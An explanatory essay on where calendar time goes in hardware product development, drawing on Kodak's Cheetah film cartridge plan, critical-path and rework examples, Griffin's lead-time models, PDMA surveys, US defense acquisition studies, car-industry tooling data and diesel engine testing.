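# Where the time goes in hardware product development

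## What a hardware development program consists of

Product development is the work that takes a firm from a perceived market opportunity to a product it can make, sell and deliver. For physical products, this takes longer than most newcomers expect. *Product Design and Development* (Ulrich and Eppinger, 2015), a widely used textbook, gives rough development times of one year for an ice cream scoop, two for a Roomba vacuum cleaner, four for Tesla's Model S and seven for the Boeing 787.

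The scoop stands out because it has only two parts and still took a year, with at most six people working on it. The airliner has 130,000 different parts, 65,000 times as many, but took only seven times as long. That was possible largely because many more people worked in parallel (Boeing's own team peaked at about 7,000), but this doesn't explain why two parts took a year. Part of any such year goes to thinking work: reading, calculating, designing, analyzing, and deciding. The rest goes to physical processes such as cutting a mold or running a durability test, to waiting for a busy machine or person, and to getting permission. The share of the calendar spent on thinking limits how much a program would shorten if only its thinking became faster.

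### One cartridge, from concept to production start

A maker of microfilm equipment asked Eastman Kodak to design a film cartridge for a new machine. Kodak normally took 24 months for such a job, but the customer wanted prototypes for a trade show in eight months and production four months later. Kodak called the project Cheetah and finished it on time. Ulrich and Eppinger print a simplified version of the project plan with 14 tasks, while the real plan had more than 100. The figures are what the team planned and may differ from what happened.

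| Task | Calendar weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and accept the specification | 2 | 8 |
| Generate and select a concept | 4 | 16 |
| Design beta cartridges | 8 | 62 |
| Produce beta cartridges | 8 | 24 |
| Develop the testing program | 5 | 24 |
| Test beta cartridges | 2 | 20 |
| Design the production cartridge, its mold and the assembly tooling (three tasks) | 14 | 116 |
| Purchase assembly equipment | 6 | 16 |
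| Fabricate molds | 10 | 16 |
| Debug molds | 4 | 24 |
| Certify the cartridge | 2 | 12 |
| Initial production run | 2 | 16 |

The textbook's generic process has six phases. Planning produces a mission statement, which names the target market, business goals and main constraints. Concept development produces a description of the product's form, function and features, usually with specifications and a business case. The Cheetah team allowed six weeks for concept development. In system-level design, a team divides the product into subsystems and decides on the layout and assembly scheme. The simplified Cheetah plan has no separate entry for this phase, probably because Kodak had already developed dozens of similar cartridges.

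In detail design, the team specifies the geometry, material and tolerances of every unique part, lists the parts to buy, and plans fabrication and assembly. At Kodak, this phase included the "beta" cartridges, which were prototypes close to the final product. Next, in testing and refinement, the team tests preproduction versions and changes the design based on the results. Kodak's engineers also prepared the tooling in this phase, most importantly the injection mold, the metal tool that shapes molten plastic into parts. In production ramp-up, workers make the product on the intended production system, learn the job and fix the remaining problems. Managers normally review the project at the end of each phase and decide whether it can continue.

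Phase names are a poor guide to the work done in each phase. Kodak's plan puts 204 person-weeks under "testing and refinement", but 116 of them are design. Authors also disagree on where the phases begin. *On the Interaction between the Engineering Design and the Development Process Models* (2011) points out that writers on new product development place concept work inside planning, while writers on engineering design place it after planning. Figures for "the planning phase" therefore cover different work in the two fields.

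### The design-build-test cycle

Within these phases, engineers repeat a smaller loop in which they design something, make a physical or virtual version, test it, and use the result to design again. *Test Environments in Engineering Design* (Tronvoll, Elverum and Welo, 2016) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who in 1969 described a cycle of generating and testing alternatives. Clark and Fujimoto added prototype building in 1989. *Managing Experimentation in the Design of New Products* (Thomke, 1998) split the test step into running the test and analyzing it, and attributed a significant part of the total cost and time of innovation to such experiments.

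The split between steps is useful here because designing and analyzing are thinking work, while building and running mostly are not, unless the prototype is a computer model. Teams still build physical prototypes because a model can only show effects that somebody put into it, whereas a real object is subject to all the laws of physics. In Ulrich and Eppinger's example, iRobot engineers ran a pull test on coatings for a robot's gripper fingers and discovered that some of the coatings with good grip wore badly.

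Some rounds of the cycle don't improve the product. When Tronvoll and his colleagues tested the seals of a temporary flood barrier in a plastic tub of water, the tub was too weak, so they built a plywood tank. They also repeated some rounds of simulating a plastic version of the barrier just to get the simulation to run. A count of the cycles in a project's history will include rounds like these unless the team recorded what each round was for.

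### Lead time and effort

Lead time is the calendar time from a stated start of a program to a stated end. Effort is the hours people work on it. As the table shows, a task that takes less effort can take more calendar time. Designing the beta cartridges takes 62 person-weeks of effort over eight calendar weeks, while fabricating the molds takes about a quarter of that effort but ten calendar weeks. Because the molds account for under 5 percent of the program's effort, an analyst who divided the program by timesheets would hardly notice them.

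Adding people doesn't reliably shorten the lead time. The plan's 354 person-weeks equal about seven full-time people over a 50-week year. Kodak's staffing plan listed twelve people, several of them part-time, because a project needs much of a mold designer's time for a few months and very little for the rest of the year.

A task's calendar duration can include waiting as well as work. Ten weeks for molds may include days when the job sits in the mold shop's queue. The Cheetah team was worried enough about delays there that it planned to reserve a quarter of the shop's capacity for three months. Budget approvals had delayed earlier cartridge projects, so the project leader started seeking signatures early. Planners also pad their estimates to allow for such delays. Ulrich and Eppinger cite the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt, who estimated that the padding doubles the nominal length of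 a task. If that is even roughly right, a planned schedule is weak evidence of how long the work takes.

### The critical path

Some of the calendar can shrink without anyone receiving the product sooner. Take four tasks from the Kodak plan. The team designs the beta cartridges in eight weeks. One group then produces them, which takes eight weeks, while another develops the testing program in five. The two-week test needs both the cartridges and the program. That gives two chains:

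- design, produce, test: 8 + 8 + 2 = 18 weeks
- design, develop the testing program, test: 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 weeks

The test can't finish before week 18. If a better tool halved the time for developing the testing program, from 5 weeks to 2.5, the second chain would drop from 15 weeks to 12.5, but the test would still finish at week 18 because the engineers would wait longer for something to test. Halving the production time for the cartridges would shorten their chain from 18 weeks to 14. The other chain, at 15 weeks, would then set the finish date, so saving four weeks on production would move the finish only three weeks earlier.

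*Best Practice 6*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines the critical path as the longest continuous sequence of activities, which determines the earliest completion date. The slack on other tasks is called float, and the testing program has three weeks of it. GAO warns managers against confusing "critical" with "important". A routine task such as training may be on the critical path while the work everyone worries about has weeks of float. The path also changes during a program as tasks slip or finish early, so a list of critical tasks drawn up at the start may be wrong by the middle.

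### Iteration and rework

In practice, people repeat tasks, which the four-task example leaves out. Iteration is repeating a task because of new information, whether or not anyone planned the repeat. Rework is iteration in which the first result was wrong or relied on something wrong.

Cheetah had both iteration and rework. The designs of the production cartridge, the mold and the assembly tooling each depended on the other two, so the specialists had to pass provisional answers back and forth until everything fitted. This iteration did not result from a mistake. In its risk plan, the team rated rework of the mold as the most serious risk.

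Ulrich and Eppinger give the example of a mold that has a 30 percent chance of producing parts that don't fit. If every new attempt carried the same risk, a team would need an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, rounds of mold-building. In the example, checking the fit on a prototype part first lowers the risk at the mold to 5 percent, which reduces the average to about 1.05 rounds. But the prototype now carries the 30 percent risk and needs an average of 1.43 rounds of its own. Prototyping therefore saves 0.38 of a mold round and adds 1.43 prototype rounds, so on average it shortens the schedule only if a prototype round takes less than about a quarter as long as a mold round.

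Standard scheduling charts don't show any of this well. Ford and Sterman (1997), in *Dynamic Modeling of Product Development Processes*, argue that critical-path methods reduce the amount of work, the staff and the process to a single duration for each task, and tend to ignore iteration or hide it in that duration. The Kodak chart, for example, can't show a loop, so the three interdependent design tasks appear as a single 14-week block.

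### How researchers measure a program

Evidence on where the time goes comes from four kinds of study, and they fail in different ways.

Surveys across firms include the widest range of companies. Researchers ask managers how long their programs took and how they ran them, then compare industries or look for what the fast programs share. The answers are recollections and opinions, managers may define a program's "start" differently, and researchers learn little about what happened week by week. Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) includes an informal example. Donald Reinertsen, one of its two authors, surveyed managers on executive courses at the California Institute of Technology and found that the average one kept staff and equipment more than 98 percent busy. These managers weren't a random sample, however, and the figure relies on their estimates instead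 of time records.

Other researchers reconstruct a project from its records, as Ford and Sterman did for a semiconductor chip project they call Python. To follow the product definition phase, they counted the items in successive versions of the specification and the changes to them. For the design phase, they used the computer code that laid out the chip, with completion dates and notes on later revisions. The company considered the number of lines sensitive, so they measured the code in vertical inches of printout. Dated records avoid the overly favorable memories that distort surveys. They can show when engineers finished or reopened work, but not whether they spent the weeks in between working or waiting, and some of the dates may be wrong. The records probably also understate rework. In their fieldwork, Ford and Sterman saw developers hide their errors by correcting them before bringing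 a problem to colleagues.

In process mapping, a researcher studies one firm by asking what each task needs from the others, often recording the answers in a grid called a design structure matrix. Each task has a row and a column, and a mark shows that one task needs another's output. If someone also times the steps, the map can reveal waiting that no department sees as its own. The Harvard Business Review article describes a drug company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took little more than a week to perform. However, a map covers only one firm, and its contents depend on whom the researcher asks. At the chip company, a marketing representative and a product architect thought design could start when few specifications were ready, while the design manager and a designer, who would have to do that work, thought most of the design work had to wait until most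 specifications were ready.

Simulation models fitted to projects let researchers try changes that no company would pay to try for real. In Ford and Sterman's model, small units of work flow through first completion, checking, correction and coordination between phases. The rate of each activity is the smaller of two limits:

rate = min(R, W/τ)

R is the rate the available staff could manage, W is the amount of work ready for that activity, and τ is the average time the activity takes per unit when everything needed is at hand. The model includes the second limit because, with only R, unlimited staff would finish any project in almost no time. The model also restricts W to reflect the order in which real work becomes available. For example, the upper floors of a building must wait for the lower ones.

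Ford and Sterman then varied the time per unit for one activity at a time, from a quarter of its fitted value to eight times it. Project length changed most with the time for doing work the first time, and less with the time for checking, correction or coordination. This result is for one chip project as the model represents it. The simulated progress matched the records closely, with an average R² of 99 percent across four phases, but a high R² is easy to get when both curves rise from nothing to complete, and the last phase had only six data points. Different assumptions might have fitted about as well and ranked the activities differently.

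## Deciding when the clock starts and stops

A program's lead time depends on the start and end dates researchers choose, whichever method they use. Kodak's twelve months for the Cheetah cartridge ran from a customer's request to the start of production. That leaves out the time the customer spent deciding that it wanted a new machine, and any time Kodak needed after production started to reach full output.

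The clock could start when someone has the idea, when managers approve a concept, when they fund a program, or when a designer begins the first drawing. It could stop at the first prototype, the first sale, full production or, for a weapon, when the first military unit is ready to use it. The date of an idea can be hard to find because there may be no record of it. Funding decisions are documented, but engineers may already have worked on the product for months by then. The first sale also has a date, but the firm may have built that unit by hand before the production line was working.

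### One program with three lead times

Imagine a company that develops a portable water pump.

| Event | Month |
|---|---|
| An engineer proposes the pump in a memo | 0 |
| Managers approve the concept | 10 |
| The board funds the program | 14 |
| A designer starts the first drawing | 15 |
| The first prototype runs | 22 |
| The first customer buys a pump | 33 |
| The factory reaches full production | 39 |

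Three people can correctly give different development times for the same product. The head of sales wants to know how long customers had to wait, so she counts 33 months from the memo to the first sale. The finance director counts 25 months from funding to full production. The chief engineer counts seven months from the first drawing to the first prototype.

The choice also changes the breakdown. The four months the board took to fund a concept that managers had already approved make up 12 percent of the sales head's total and aren't counted in the other two. The eleven months between prototype and first sale, which we'll assume went mostly to tooling and testing, make up a third of the sales head's total and 44 percent of the finance director's, but the chief engineer's count ends before they begin. Someone using only the seven-month figure would conclude that design took up most of the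 program, and would expect far too much from faster designers.

### Griffin's two clocks

Much of the cross-industry work on this comes from Abbie Griffin, a marketing researcher. In *Measuring Product Development Time to Improve the Development Process* (1993), she argued that firms should measure their current development times before trying to cut them, and offered a set of measures. Yılmaz Taştekin (2013), in *Use of Project Similarity for Software Development Time Estimation*, describes the two intervals Griffin used. "Development time" runs from the start of design work to the product's introduction. "Concept to customer" ends at the same point but starts earlier, with concept development, so it also includes the time spent on the business case, the concept and the specification.

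Griffin used a small early data set to estimate development time for products at one fixed level of complexity. With a formal process, meaning a defined sequence of development steps, the estimate was 11.5 months plus 0.22 months for every percent of the product that changed. Without one, it was 17.2 months plus 0.36 months per percent. If half the product changed, the estimates would be 22.5 months with a formal process and 35.2 months without.

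Griffin's later model used 343 projects from 21 divisions of 11 firms, in sectors including chemicals, communications and medical products. Yılmaz Taştekin gives the fitted equations, in months:

development time = 8.4 + 4.2C + 0.09N − 1.9CF − 0.09NT

concept to customer = 10.4 + 3.7C + 0.16N + 0.1CF − 0.16NT

C is the number of main functions the product performs, and N is the percentage of the product that is new. F is 1 if the firm uses a formal process and 0 if it doesn't. T works the same way for a cross-functional team, which brings together people from several departments. For a product with three functions and a half-new design, the equations give these results:

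| | Development time | Concept to customer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.5 | 29.5 | 4.0 |
| Formal process only | 19.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| Team only | 21.0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 15.3 | 21.8 | 6.5 |

A formal process shortens development time by 5.7 months but doesn't shorten concept-to-customer time. Firms with a formal process may do more of the work before the development clock starts, in which case their customers wait just as long. But the equations aren't precise enough to settle this. For a product with ten functions, no new design, no formal process and no team, they give a development time of 50.4 months and a concept-to-customer time of 47.4 months, which is impossible because concept-to-customer time includes development time.

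The estimates for complexity and newness need similar care. Each extra main function adds 4.2 months of development time, or 2.3 with a formal process. What counts as a main function is a matter of judgment, so two analysts could easily differ by one function and therefore by several months. A half-new design adds 4.5 months, but in the fitted model a cross-functional team eliminates that increase. Griffin (1997), in *The Effect of Project and Process Characteristics on Product Development Cycle Time*, concludes more modestly that teams matter more when less of the design carries over from the previous generation, and that a formal process matters more for complex products.

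Nobody assigned teams or processes to these projects at random, and firms that use these teams or processes may also have better managers or easier projects. Mallick and Schroeder, who later analyzed 266 projects from the automotive, electronics and machinery industries in nine countries, called the evidence inconclusive that integrated teams improve development success. Yılmaz Taştekin checked Griffin's model against the time spent on requirements work in nine projects at three organizations. The predictions were compatible with the results for the four projects that included hardware, but failed for the five that were only software. Four projects are too few to confirm the model for hardware in general.

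### Average lead times across industries

The averages depend heavily on how new the product is. In Griffin's work, products new to the world took about 53 months, products new only to the firm took 36, and next-generation products took 22.

More recent figures come from the Product Development and Management Association (PDMA), which surveyed firms in 1990 (189 responses), 1995 (383), 2004 (416), 2012 (453) and 2021 (651). *Introduction to the Survey*, in the PDMA Handbook of New Product Development, describes the association's three categories of project. Radical projects are new to the world. The middle group contains new product lines, additions to existing lines and next-generation products. Incremental projects include improvements and cost reductions, but also "repositionings", in which a firm may market an existing product in a new way and do hardly any engineering.

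*Best practices in new product development and innovation*, by Knudsen, von Zedtwitz and colleagues, reports that radical projects averaged 52 weeks in the 2021 results, down from 85 in 2012. The average for projects between radical and incremental fell from 59 weeks to 43, while incremental projects took about as long as before.

The 2021 survey doesn't show that firms now develop radical hardware in a year, because only 35 percent of the business units in its sample made mostly physical goods and 37 percent sold mostly services. North American firms had dominated the earlier surveys but made up only 6 percent of this one, so Knudsen and colleagues advise caution about comparisons between the surveys. Some of the 38 percent drop for radical projects may be real, but the published averages can't separate a real decrease from the effect of the change in who answered.

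The gap between these surveys and Griffin's projects is even wider, since Griffin's 53 months (about 230 weeks) is nearly three times the PDMA's 2012 figure for radical projects. Griffin collected data on individual projects, whereas the PDMA asked managers about their business unit's projects in general, and the two samples contained different firms. A planner who uses either number as a benchmark for a new machine could be wrong by years.

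The surveys also show why the early period matters. *The Best vs. the Rest* (Markham and Lee, 2013) found that most of the time firms saved between 2004 and 2012 came from development. The "front end", the work before development starts, took about as long as before. A firm that measured only development would therefore have seen a larger percentage improvement than its customers did.

### Has defense development slowed down?

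US defense programs are better documented than most commercial ones, and many officials believe they are taking longer and longer. In *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times*, Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues (2015) found no official definition of "cycle time", the Department of Defense's usual term for lead time. One department initiative described it as the time from concept to fielding, but the department's performance reports appeared to use the length of development contracts. Van Atta and colleagues preferred to start at the Materiel Development Decision, when the department normally specifies a need that requires a major new system.

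An interval that is easier to measure runs from Milestone B, the decision to let a program enter engineering and manufacturing development, to initial operational capability, roughly when the first unit can use the system. Tate (2016) used nearly this definition in *Acquisition Cycle Time*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organization, but counted from program initiation. For most programs, initiation came at or just before Milestone B, but for some it came at Milestone A, an earlier review, or even before that.

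Tate had data on about 100 programs and parts of programs. The median duration was roughly eight years, with no trend since the late 1980s. That held for aircraft, ships, ground systems and space systems. The programs with the largest procurement budgets did take longer over time, and Tate suggests that these highly visible cases may have created the impression of a general slowdown.

Delays against the original plan may have added to that impression. Tate found no overall trend in these either, although they grew worse for space systems and for command, communications and intelligence systems. To test whether the plans were realistic, he compared each one with the average for its type of system. A program that planned to take six years when similar ones took eight would score (8 − 6)/8, or 25 percent, for optimism. The more optimistic programs slipped more, and on average they slipped by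 a larger percentage than their optimism score. Tate thought this might mean that optimism has cascading effects or is a symptom of a deeper problem. But some of the difference arises because slip is measured against the shorter, planned time. If the six-year program takes the usual eight years, it overruns its plan by 33 percent, which exceeds its optimism score even without cascading effects.

Tate's explanation for long programs is mainly technical. He cites Gene Bearden of The Aerospace Corporation, who scored space probes on a complexity index from 0 to 1 and fitted this curve:

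development time in months = 20.1 × e^(1.72 × complexity)

On the curve, a probe that scores 0.2 would take about 28 months, and one that scores 0.8 would take about 80. Nearly all the missions that failed completely or partly had taken less time than the curve predicted. A comparison of lead times alone would count those missions as fast programs.

Software may now set the minimum development time for some weapons. When Tate applied a standard software estimating model to recent software-heavy programs, the predicted durations were slightly shorter than the actual ones. He used only a notional curve, so this is suggestive at best. If software does set the minimum, thinking work makes up a larger part of those programs than you would expect from their hardware.

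### How comparisons go wrong

*Cycle-times and Cycles of Acquisition Reform* (Dwyer, Tidwell and colleagues, 2020) extended the defense comparison back to 1962. It covered 237 completed programs and 39 active ones, and also found no significant trend in cycle time. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but they share some weaknesses.

Neither study could include a real finish date for a cancelled program. Dwyer and colleagues excluded such programs because their data became unreliable after cancellation. Excluding them leaves out a lot of activity. Tate cites an Army review that found only about a quarter of the Army's spending on development and testing between 1995 and 2009 went to programs that delivered something to the field.

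Leaving out cancelled programs can skew the average lead time, depending on why they ended. If managers cancelled a program because it would have been obsolete on delivery, leaving it out makes development look faster than it was. If the technology could never have worked, the program has no meaningful lead time to include. Cancellations also hide how long a need goes unmet. By Tate's account, the Marine Corps had been trying since 1995 to obtain a fast, long-range amphibious troop carrier, and didn't expect to field one before 2025. Each successive program had its own clock, so no single program's lead time covers the full 30 years.

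Leaving out unfinished programs can make recent programs look faster than older ones. Suppose an analyst in 2020 looks at programs that began in 2014 and counts only those that have finished. None of them can have taken more than about six years, so programs from 2014 will look faster than programs from 1994 even if nothing has changed. When Dwyer and colleagues left out active programs, the most recent group appeared faster than earlier ones.

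They therefore included active programs, using their planned finish dates. But plans slip, so this can also make recent programs look too fast. One alternative is to record each unfinished program as having taken at least its current age, and to use statistical methods designed for such data. Tate instead grouped programs by the year they became operational. This avoids comparing old programs with only the recent ones that finished quickly, but a slowdown among newly started programs would take years to appear. Neither study therefore rules out a more recent slowdown.

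A firm's average development time can also change because its mix of products changes. Yılmaz Taştekin gives an example, based on earlier work by Carter, of a company whose portfolio is 40 percent new products, 50 percent derivatives of existing products and 10 percent minor variants. These take 24, 8 and 6 months, so the company's average is 14.2 months. If the mix shifts to 20 percent new products, 60 percent derivatives and 20 percent variants, the average falls by 24 percent to 10.8 months, although no project has become faster.

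Omitting the time before the formal start may be the hardest error to notice, because those months often have no program name or budget. Griffin, Langerak and Eling (2013), in *A Stage-Wise Approach to Exploring Performance Effects of Cycle Time Reduction*, point out that most studies of how lead time affects a product's performance treat lead time as a whole, without separating the front end from development and commercialization.

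Public debate is even less consistent about when the clock starts and stops. In a 2017 hearing, Senator Angus King said that Boeing needed about seven years to take an aircraft from concept to flight and the military needed 23. Dwyer and colleagues found an average of 6.3 years for 52 military fixed-wing aircraft, measured mostly from Milestone B to initial operational capability. They suggest that the senator may have included research done before Milestone B, or may have mistaken one of the worst cases for the average. One such case, the V-22 tilt-rotor aircraft, took about 21 years.

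The research and decisions before Milestone B can take a long time. Van Atta and colleagues examined six programs that the department had started within the previous six years. Most answered needs that the military first put in writing between 2004 and 2010, and most were due to become operational in 2020 or later. A typical program in that group would therefore take ten years or more to go from stated need to first use, even if everything went to plan.

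## Dividing the schedule into design, build and test

Once researchers have chosen a program's start and end, they can ask how much of the lead time between them went to designing, building and testing. In most hardware programs these phases overlap, so their lengths add up to more than the lead time. Subtracting dates would answer the question only if each phase started after the previous one had finished.

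### Sharing out the overlapped months

Suppose a company develops a kitchen mixer in 18 months. Its designers work from month 0 to month 8. They settle the shape of the housing first and send it to a toolmaker at month 4. The toolmaker takes ten months to make the mold and deliver the first production parts. Testers start testing early samples at month 10, but the certification test needs production parts and the finished design, so it runs from month 14 to month 18.

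| Phase | Months | Length | Overlapped months split equally | Months that held up the finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0–8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Build | 4–14 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Test | 10–18 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | | 26 | 18 | 18 |

The phase lengths add up to 26 months because two phases overlap for eight of the project's 18 months. Splitting those eight months equally between the overlapping phases brings the total back to 18, but it also gives each phase six months, which makes the mold look no more important to the schedule than the design work.

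The last column comes from following the critical path back from the finish. The certification test began when the production parts arrived at month 14, so testing gets the final four months. The toolmaker began when the housing design arrived at month 4, so building gets the ten months before that test. Design gets the first four months, because the designers finished the rest of their work six months before it was needed for the certification test. The tests on early samples didn't delay anything either, so the time spent on them isn't counted.

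The figures in this column are upper limits on what the company could save by speeding up one phase, because a large saving can move the critical path, as it did in the Kodak example. Even if the toolmaker delivered instantly, the certification test could not start until the design was finished in month 8, so the company would save six months, not ten.

Analysts can do this only if they know which task was waiting for which, and many project records contain only dates. Dates alone still give a range for how long a phase held up the finish. Unless the whole program was waiting for something else, the minimum is the number of months in which the phase ran alone, and the maximum is its full length. For the mixer's build phase, the range is two to ten months.

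The mixer example is also tidier than most real programs, because each kind of work happens in one block. In *Highlighting the Importance of Testing in the Product Development Process*, Tahera, Eckert and Earl (2015) studied British manufacturers and found that design and testing were closely intertwined throughout development. Phase names are therefore as unreliable here as in Kodak's plan, so it is safer to label each task by the kind of work it involves.

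### What the car studies timed

Some of the most detailed phase data come from the car industry. For *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (1987), Clark, Chew and Fujimoto used questionnaires, interviews and internal documents to study 29 major projects at 20 carmakers in Japan, the United States and Europe. The cars went on sale between 1980 and 1987. Lead time, from the start of concept work to market introduction, averaged 54.2 months and ranged from 35 to 97. The companies chose which projects to submit and tended to pick ones they considered successful, so ordinary projects may have taken longer.

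To measure overlap, Clark and colleagues added up the durations of the engineering phases and divided the sum by the total engineering lead time. The ratio was 1.63 in Japan, 1.53 in the United States and 1.37 in Europe. If engineering had only two phases, designing the car and preparing to manufacture it, the Japanese firms would have had both under way for 63 percent of the time. Adding up their phase lengths would therefore overstate their engineering time by 63 percent. The researchers considered the ratio only a rough indicator because it groups thousands of tasks into a few broad phases.

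The start of tooling work divides the lead time into two parts that don't overlap. *Investigation of the Duration and Efficiency of New Product Development Programs* (Cross, 1988), a student report based on Clark's draft papers, puts that start at month 15 in Japan, month 31 in the United States and month 26 in Europe. The average lead times were 42.6, 61.9 and 62.6 months, which leaves about 28, 31 and 37 months between the start of tooling work and the first sale.

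On these figures, the American projects took about 19 months longer than the Japanese ones, and 16 of those months came before tooling work began. The European projects took 20 months longer, with 11 of them before tooling. The Japanese firms therefore saved time by starting on tools much sooner, often while the design was still changing, and not only by making them faster.

A larger follow-up supports the Japanese figure. Nobeoka and Fujimoto's *製品開発の組織能力* (2004), a Japanese-language paper on how carmakers organize development, combined three rounds of the same research program into a sample of 74 projects from 22 firms. It found that in the early 1980s Japanese carmakers began process engineering, the work of preparing for production, about 27 months before the first sale. The paper usually dated that start from the planning of the large dies that press body panels. The two figures come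 partly from the same projects, so their agreement mainly suggests that Cross copied the number correctly.

Clark (1989), in *Project Scope and Project Performance*, split the schedule of each of the original 29 projects at a different point, the date top management approved the program. He studied the effect of a team designing more new parts itself instead of using existing parts or leaving the engineering to suppliers. Japanese teams did 57 percent of the total engineering themselves, and American teams did 66 percent. In Clark's statistical model, moving from the Japanese to the American share adds about five months to planning but has no clear effect on the time after approval.

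That result is surprising, because most of the parts engineering happens after approval. Clark attributes it to the difficulty of planning and coordinating a project with many new in-house parts. Clark and Fujimoto (1989), in *Lead Time in Automobile Product Development*, also concluded that planning and engineering times depend on different things. Product innovation affected planning time, while manufacturing process innovation affected engineering time. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the sample had only 29 projects, but the difference between the two phases is a reason not to apply one percentage saving to a whole program.

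### Electronics, spacecraft and a film cartridge

Published durations for consumer electronics are less systematic. Samuel Weiss, a former Apple product design engineer, gives estimates on the website of Instrumental, a company he co-founded that sells software for tracking parts through production. In a single round of design, build and test, he writes, design takes a couple of weeks. Simple parts take weeks to make and complex ones take months. Final assembly takes two weeks or more. Most test results arrive between a few days and two weeks later, although life tests can run for months.

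If design takes two weeks, parts four, assembly two and testing two, design makes up 20 percent of a ten-week round. If one complex part took 12 weeks instead of four, the round would last 18 weeks and design would make up 11 percent. These shares are only illustrations, because Weiss's ranges come from experience and not from a sample of projects, and his company sells a product meant to speed up this process.

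The table lists these estimates alongside the car data and one round from Kodak's plan for its Cheetah film cartridge. The car figures cover whole programs, while the others cover a single round.

| Product and evidence | Design | Build | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Japan (12 projects) | 15 months before tooling work starts | 28 months from then to first sale | Included in the other two |
| Cars, United States (6 projects) | 31 months before tooling work starts | 31 months from then to first sale | Included in the other two |
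| Cars, Europe (11 projects) | 26 months before tooling work starts | 37 months from then to first sale | Included in the other two |
| Consumer electronics (one engineer's estimates) | About 2 weeks | Weeks to months for parts, then 2 weeks or more for assembly | Days to 2 weeks; months for life tests |
| Film cartridge, beta round (one plan) | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Spacecraft | No calendar figure | No calendar figure | 35–50 percent of resources, including integration |

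The columns for cars are approximate because designers kept working after tooling began, and some firms built prototypes before then. The car data therefore show how long two parts of the program took, but not how much of each part went to thinking work.

The spacecraft figure comes from *A Method for Improving Overlapping of Testing and Design* (Tahera, Earl and Eckert, 2017), which cites earlier work on the industry. It covers system-level integration and testing, in which engineers join the finished subsystems and test them as a whole. Like the person-weeks in Kodak's plan, it doesn't measure the share of calendar time. The same paper cites an estimate that testing accounts for up to half of development cost in industries that test physical products heavily, but that doesn't measure calendar time either.

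For electronic components, the best evidence concerns which firms reached each milestone first. *New Product Development Structures and Time-to-Market* covers more than 200 new products from three manufacturers that dominated one segment of the industry. It compares a concentrated development organization, which gathers the work in one place, with a distributed one. The concentrated organization produced prototypes faster, but the distributed one reached volume production sooner. A manager who wanted to sell in quantity would therefore have chosen the wrong organization by looking only at the time to the first prototype.

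Datar, Jordan and colleagues (1997), in *Advantages of Time-Based New Product Development in a Fast-Cycle Industry*, studied three suppliers of computer components and divided development into concept generation, prototyping and volume production. Being ahead of competitors went with a higher market share, but the difference in market share was smaller for a lead in prototyping than for a lead in either of the other stages.

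### What sets the build time

Making a part can take a long time because of the machining, the skill of the toolmakers, or the wait for a supplier's next free slot. To make a die for a car body, toolmakers design it, cast it, machine it, press trial panels and correct the surface until the panels fit. In the Japanese projects that Clark studied, body dies took 13 to 16 months, even though the cars ranged in price from $4,000 to $20,000. He suggested that tasks like this, which every project includes and which vary little in length, might explain why more elaborate cars didn't clearly take longer to develop.

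Firms differed a great deal in how long they took to make dies, even though metal behaves the same way everywhere, so physics alone doesn't explain the 13 to 16 months for a set. For the side panel, one of the slowest dies to make, Nobeoka and Fujimoto report that the time from casting to the car's first sale was 16 to 17 months in Japan and 24 months at American and European firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* attributes part of the best carmakers' speed to their use of manufacturing expertise in routine development work such as prototyping, die making and pilot runs.

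Some of that seven- or eight-month gap may not come from dies, because the interval also includes the start of production. At 12 of the firms in the 1987 study, the time from the start of production to the first sale averaged one month in Japan, two in Europe and four in the United States. If those differences persisted, they would explain one to three months of the gap.

Japanese firms later became faster still, and by the late 1990s they were starting process engineering 21 months before the first sale instead of 27. Fujimoto (1997), in *Shortening Lead Time through Early Problem Solving*, reports that some cut engineering lead time from about 30 months to about 20 or less. Five projects in the 2004 paper took about 20 months from approval of the car's styling to its first sale, and a few simple projects after that took about 15. Fifteen months is less than the 16 to 17 that firms had previously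 needed just to get from casting the side-panel die to the first sale. Unless the faster firms began casting before they approved the styling, the 16 to 17 months was well above the physical minimum.

The number of prototypes is a poor guide to build time because a workshop can build several cars at once. The average number of prototypes per project rose from 83 for cars launched in the early 1990s to 188 for those launched in the late 1990s, largely because governments tightened safety and environmental rules, but building them did not necessarily take twice as long. If a firm has only one prototype shop, though, the extra vehicles may delay other work.

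Weiss describes electronics builds that each need tens or hundreds of unique parts at the same time, and one late part can delay all the testing that follows. Suppose a build needs 100 parts and each has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time. If delays are independent, the chance that all 100 arrive on time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Machining an average part faster would hardly help, because the start date depends on the last part to arrive, which may be late because of a supplier's queue or a late order.

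### What sets the length of a test

Researchers have studied testing less than other parts of development. Tahera, Wynn and colleagues point out in *Testing in the incremental design and development of complex products* that testing takes significant time in many companies, yet very few publications report how engineers do it. The best-described case is a British diesel engine maker, where Tahera and colleagues carried out 18 interviews with eight engineers between 2011 and 2014.

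The company tests its engines in three stages. In system demonstration, engineers build a test engine, called a mule, from new parts and parts of an existing engine to find out whether the technology can deliver the required performance. In design verification, they check strength, heat transfer and other properties of the chosen design before the company pays for expensive production tooling. In product validation, they check whether normal variation in production affects performance, and complete most of the tests that regulators require. Within each stage, they address performance and emissions first, then durability and reliability.

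Each stage needs new engines or parts, which can take a long time to buy, make and set up. When they arrive late, the tests finish late. The company often can't wait for the results, because it has to submit the next design in time to order parts for the following stage. Tahera, Eckert and Earl, in *Optimizing Overlap between Testing and Design in Engineering Product Development Processes*, conclude that long procurement and slow physical tests can force a firm to redesign before testing is complete.

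Once the hardware arrives, the length of a test depends on how long each unit has to run and how many test rigs there are. If 12 engines must each run for 500 hours and the company has three rigs, the engineers need four rounds, or 2,000 hours, which is about 83 days of continuous running. Buying or renting more rigs would cut that to 42 days with six rigs and 21 days with 12. A thirteenth rig would save nothing, because each engine still has to run for 21 days. The company could finish sooner only by changing the test.

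Simulation can replace some physical tests, and the diesel company uses it heavily for that purpose. But when a regulator or customer requires a physical test, the schedule still has to include the time needed to run it.

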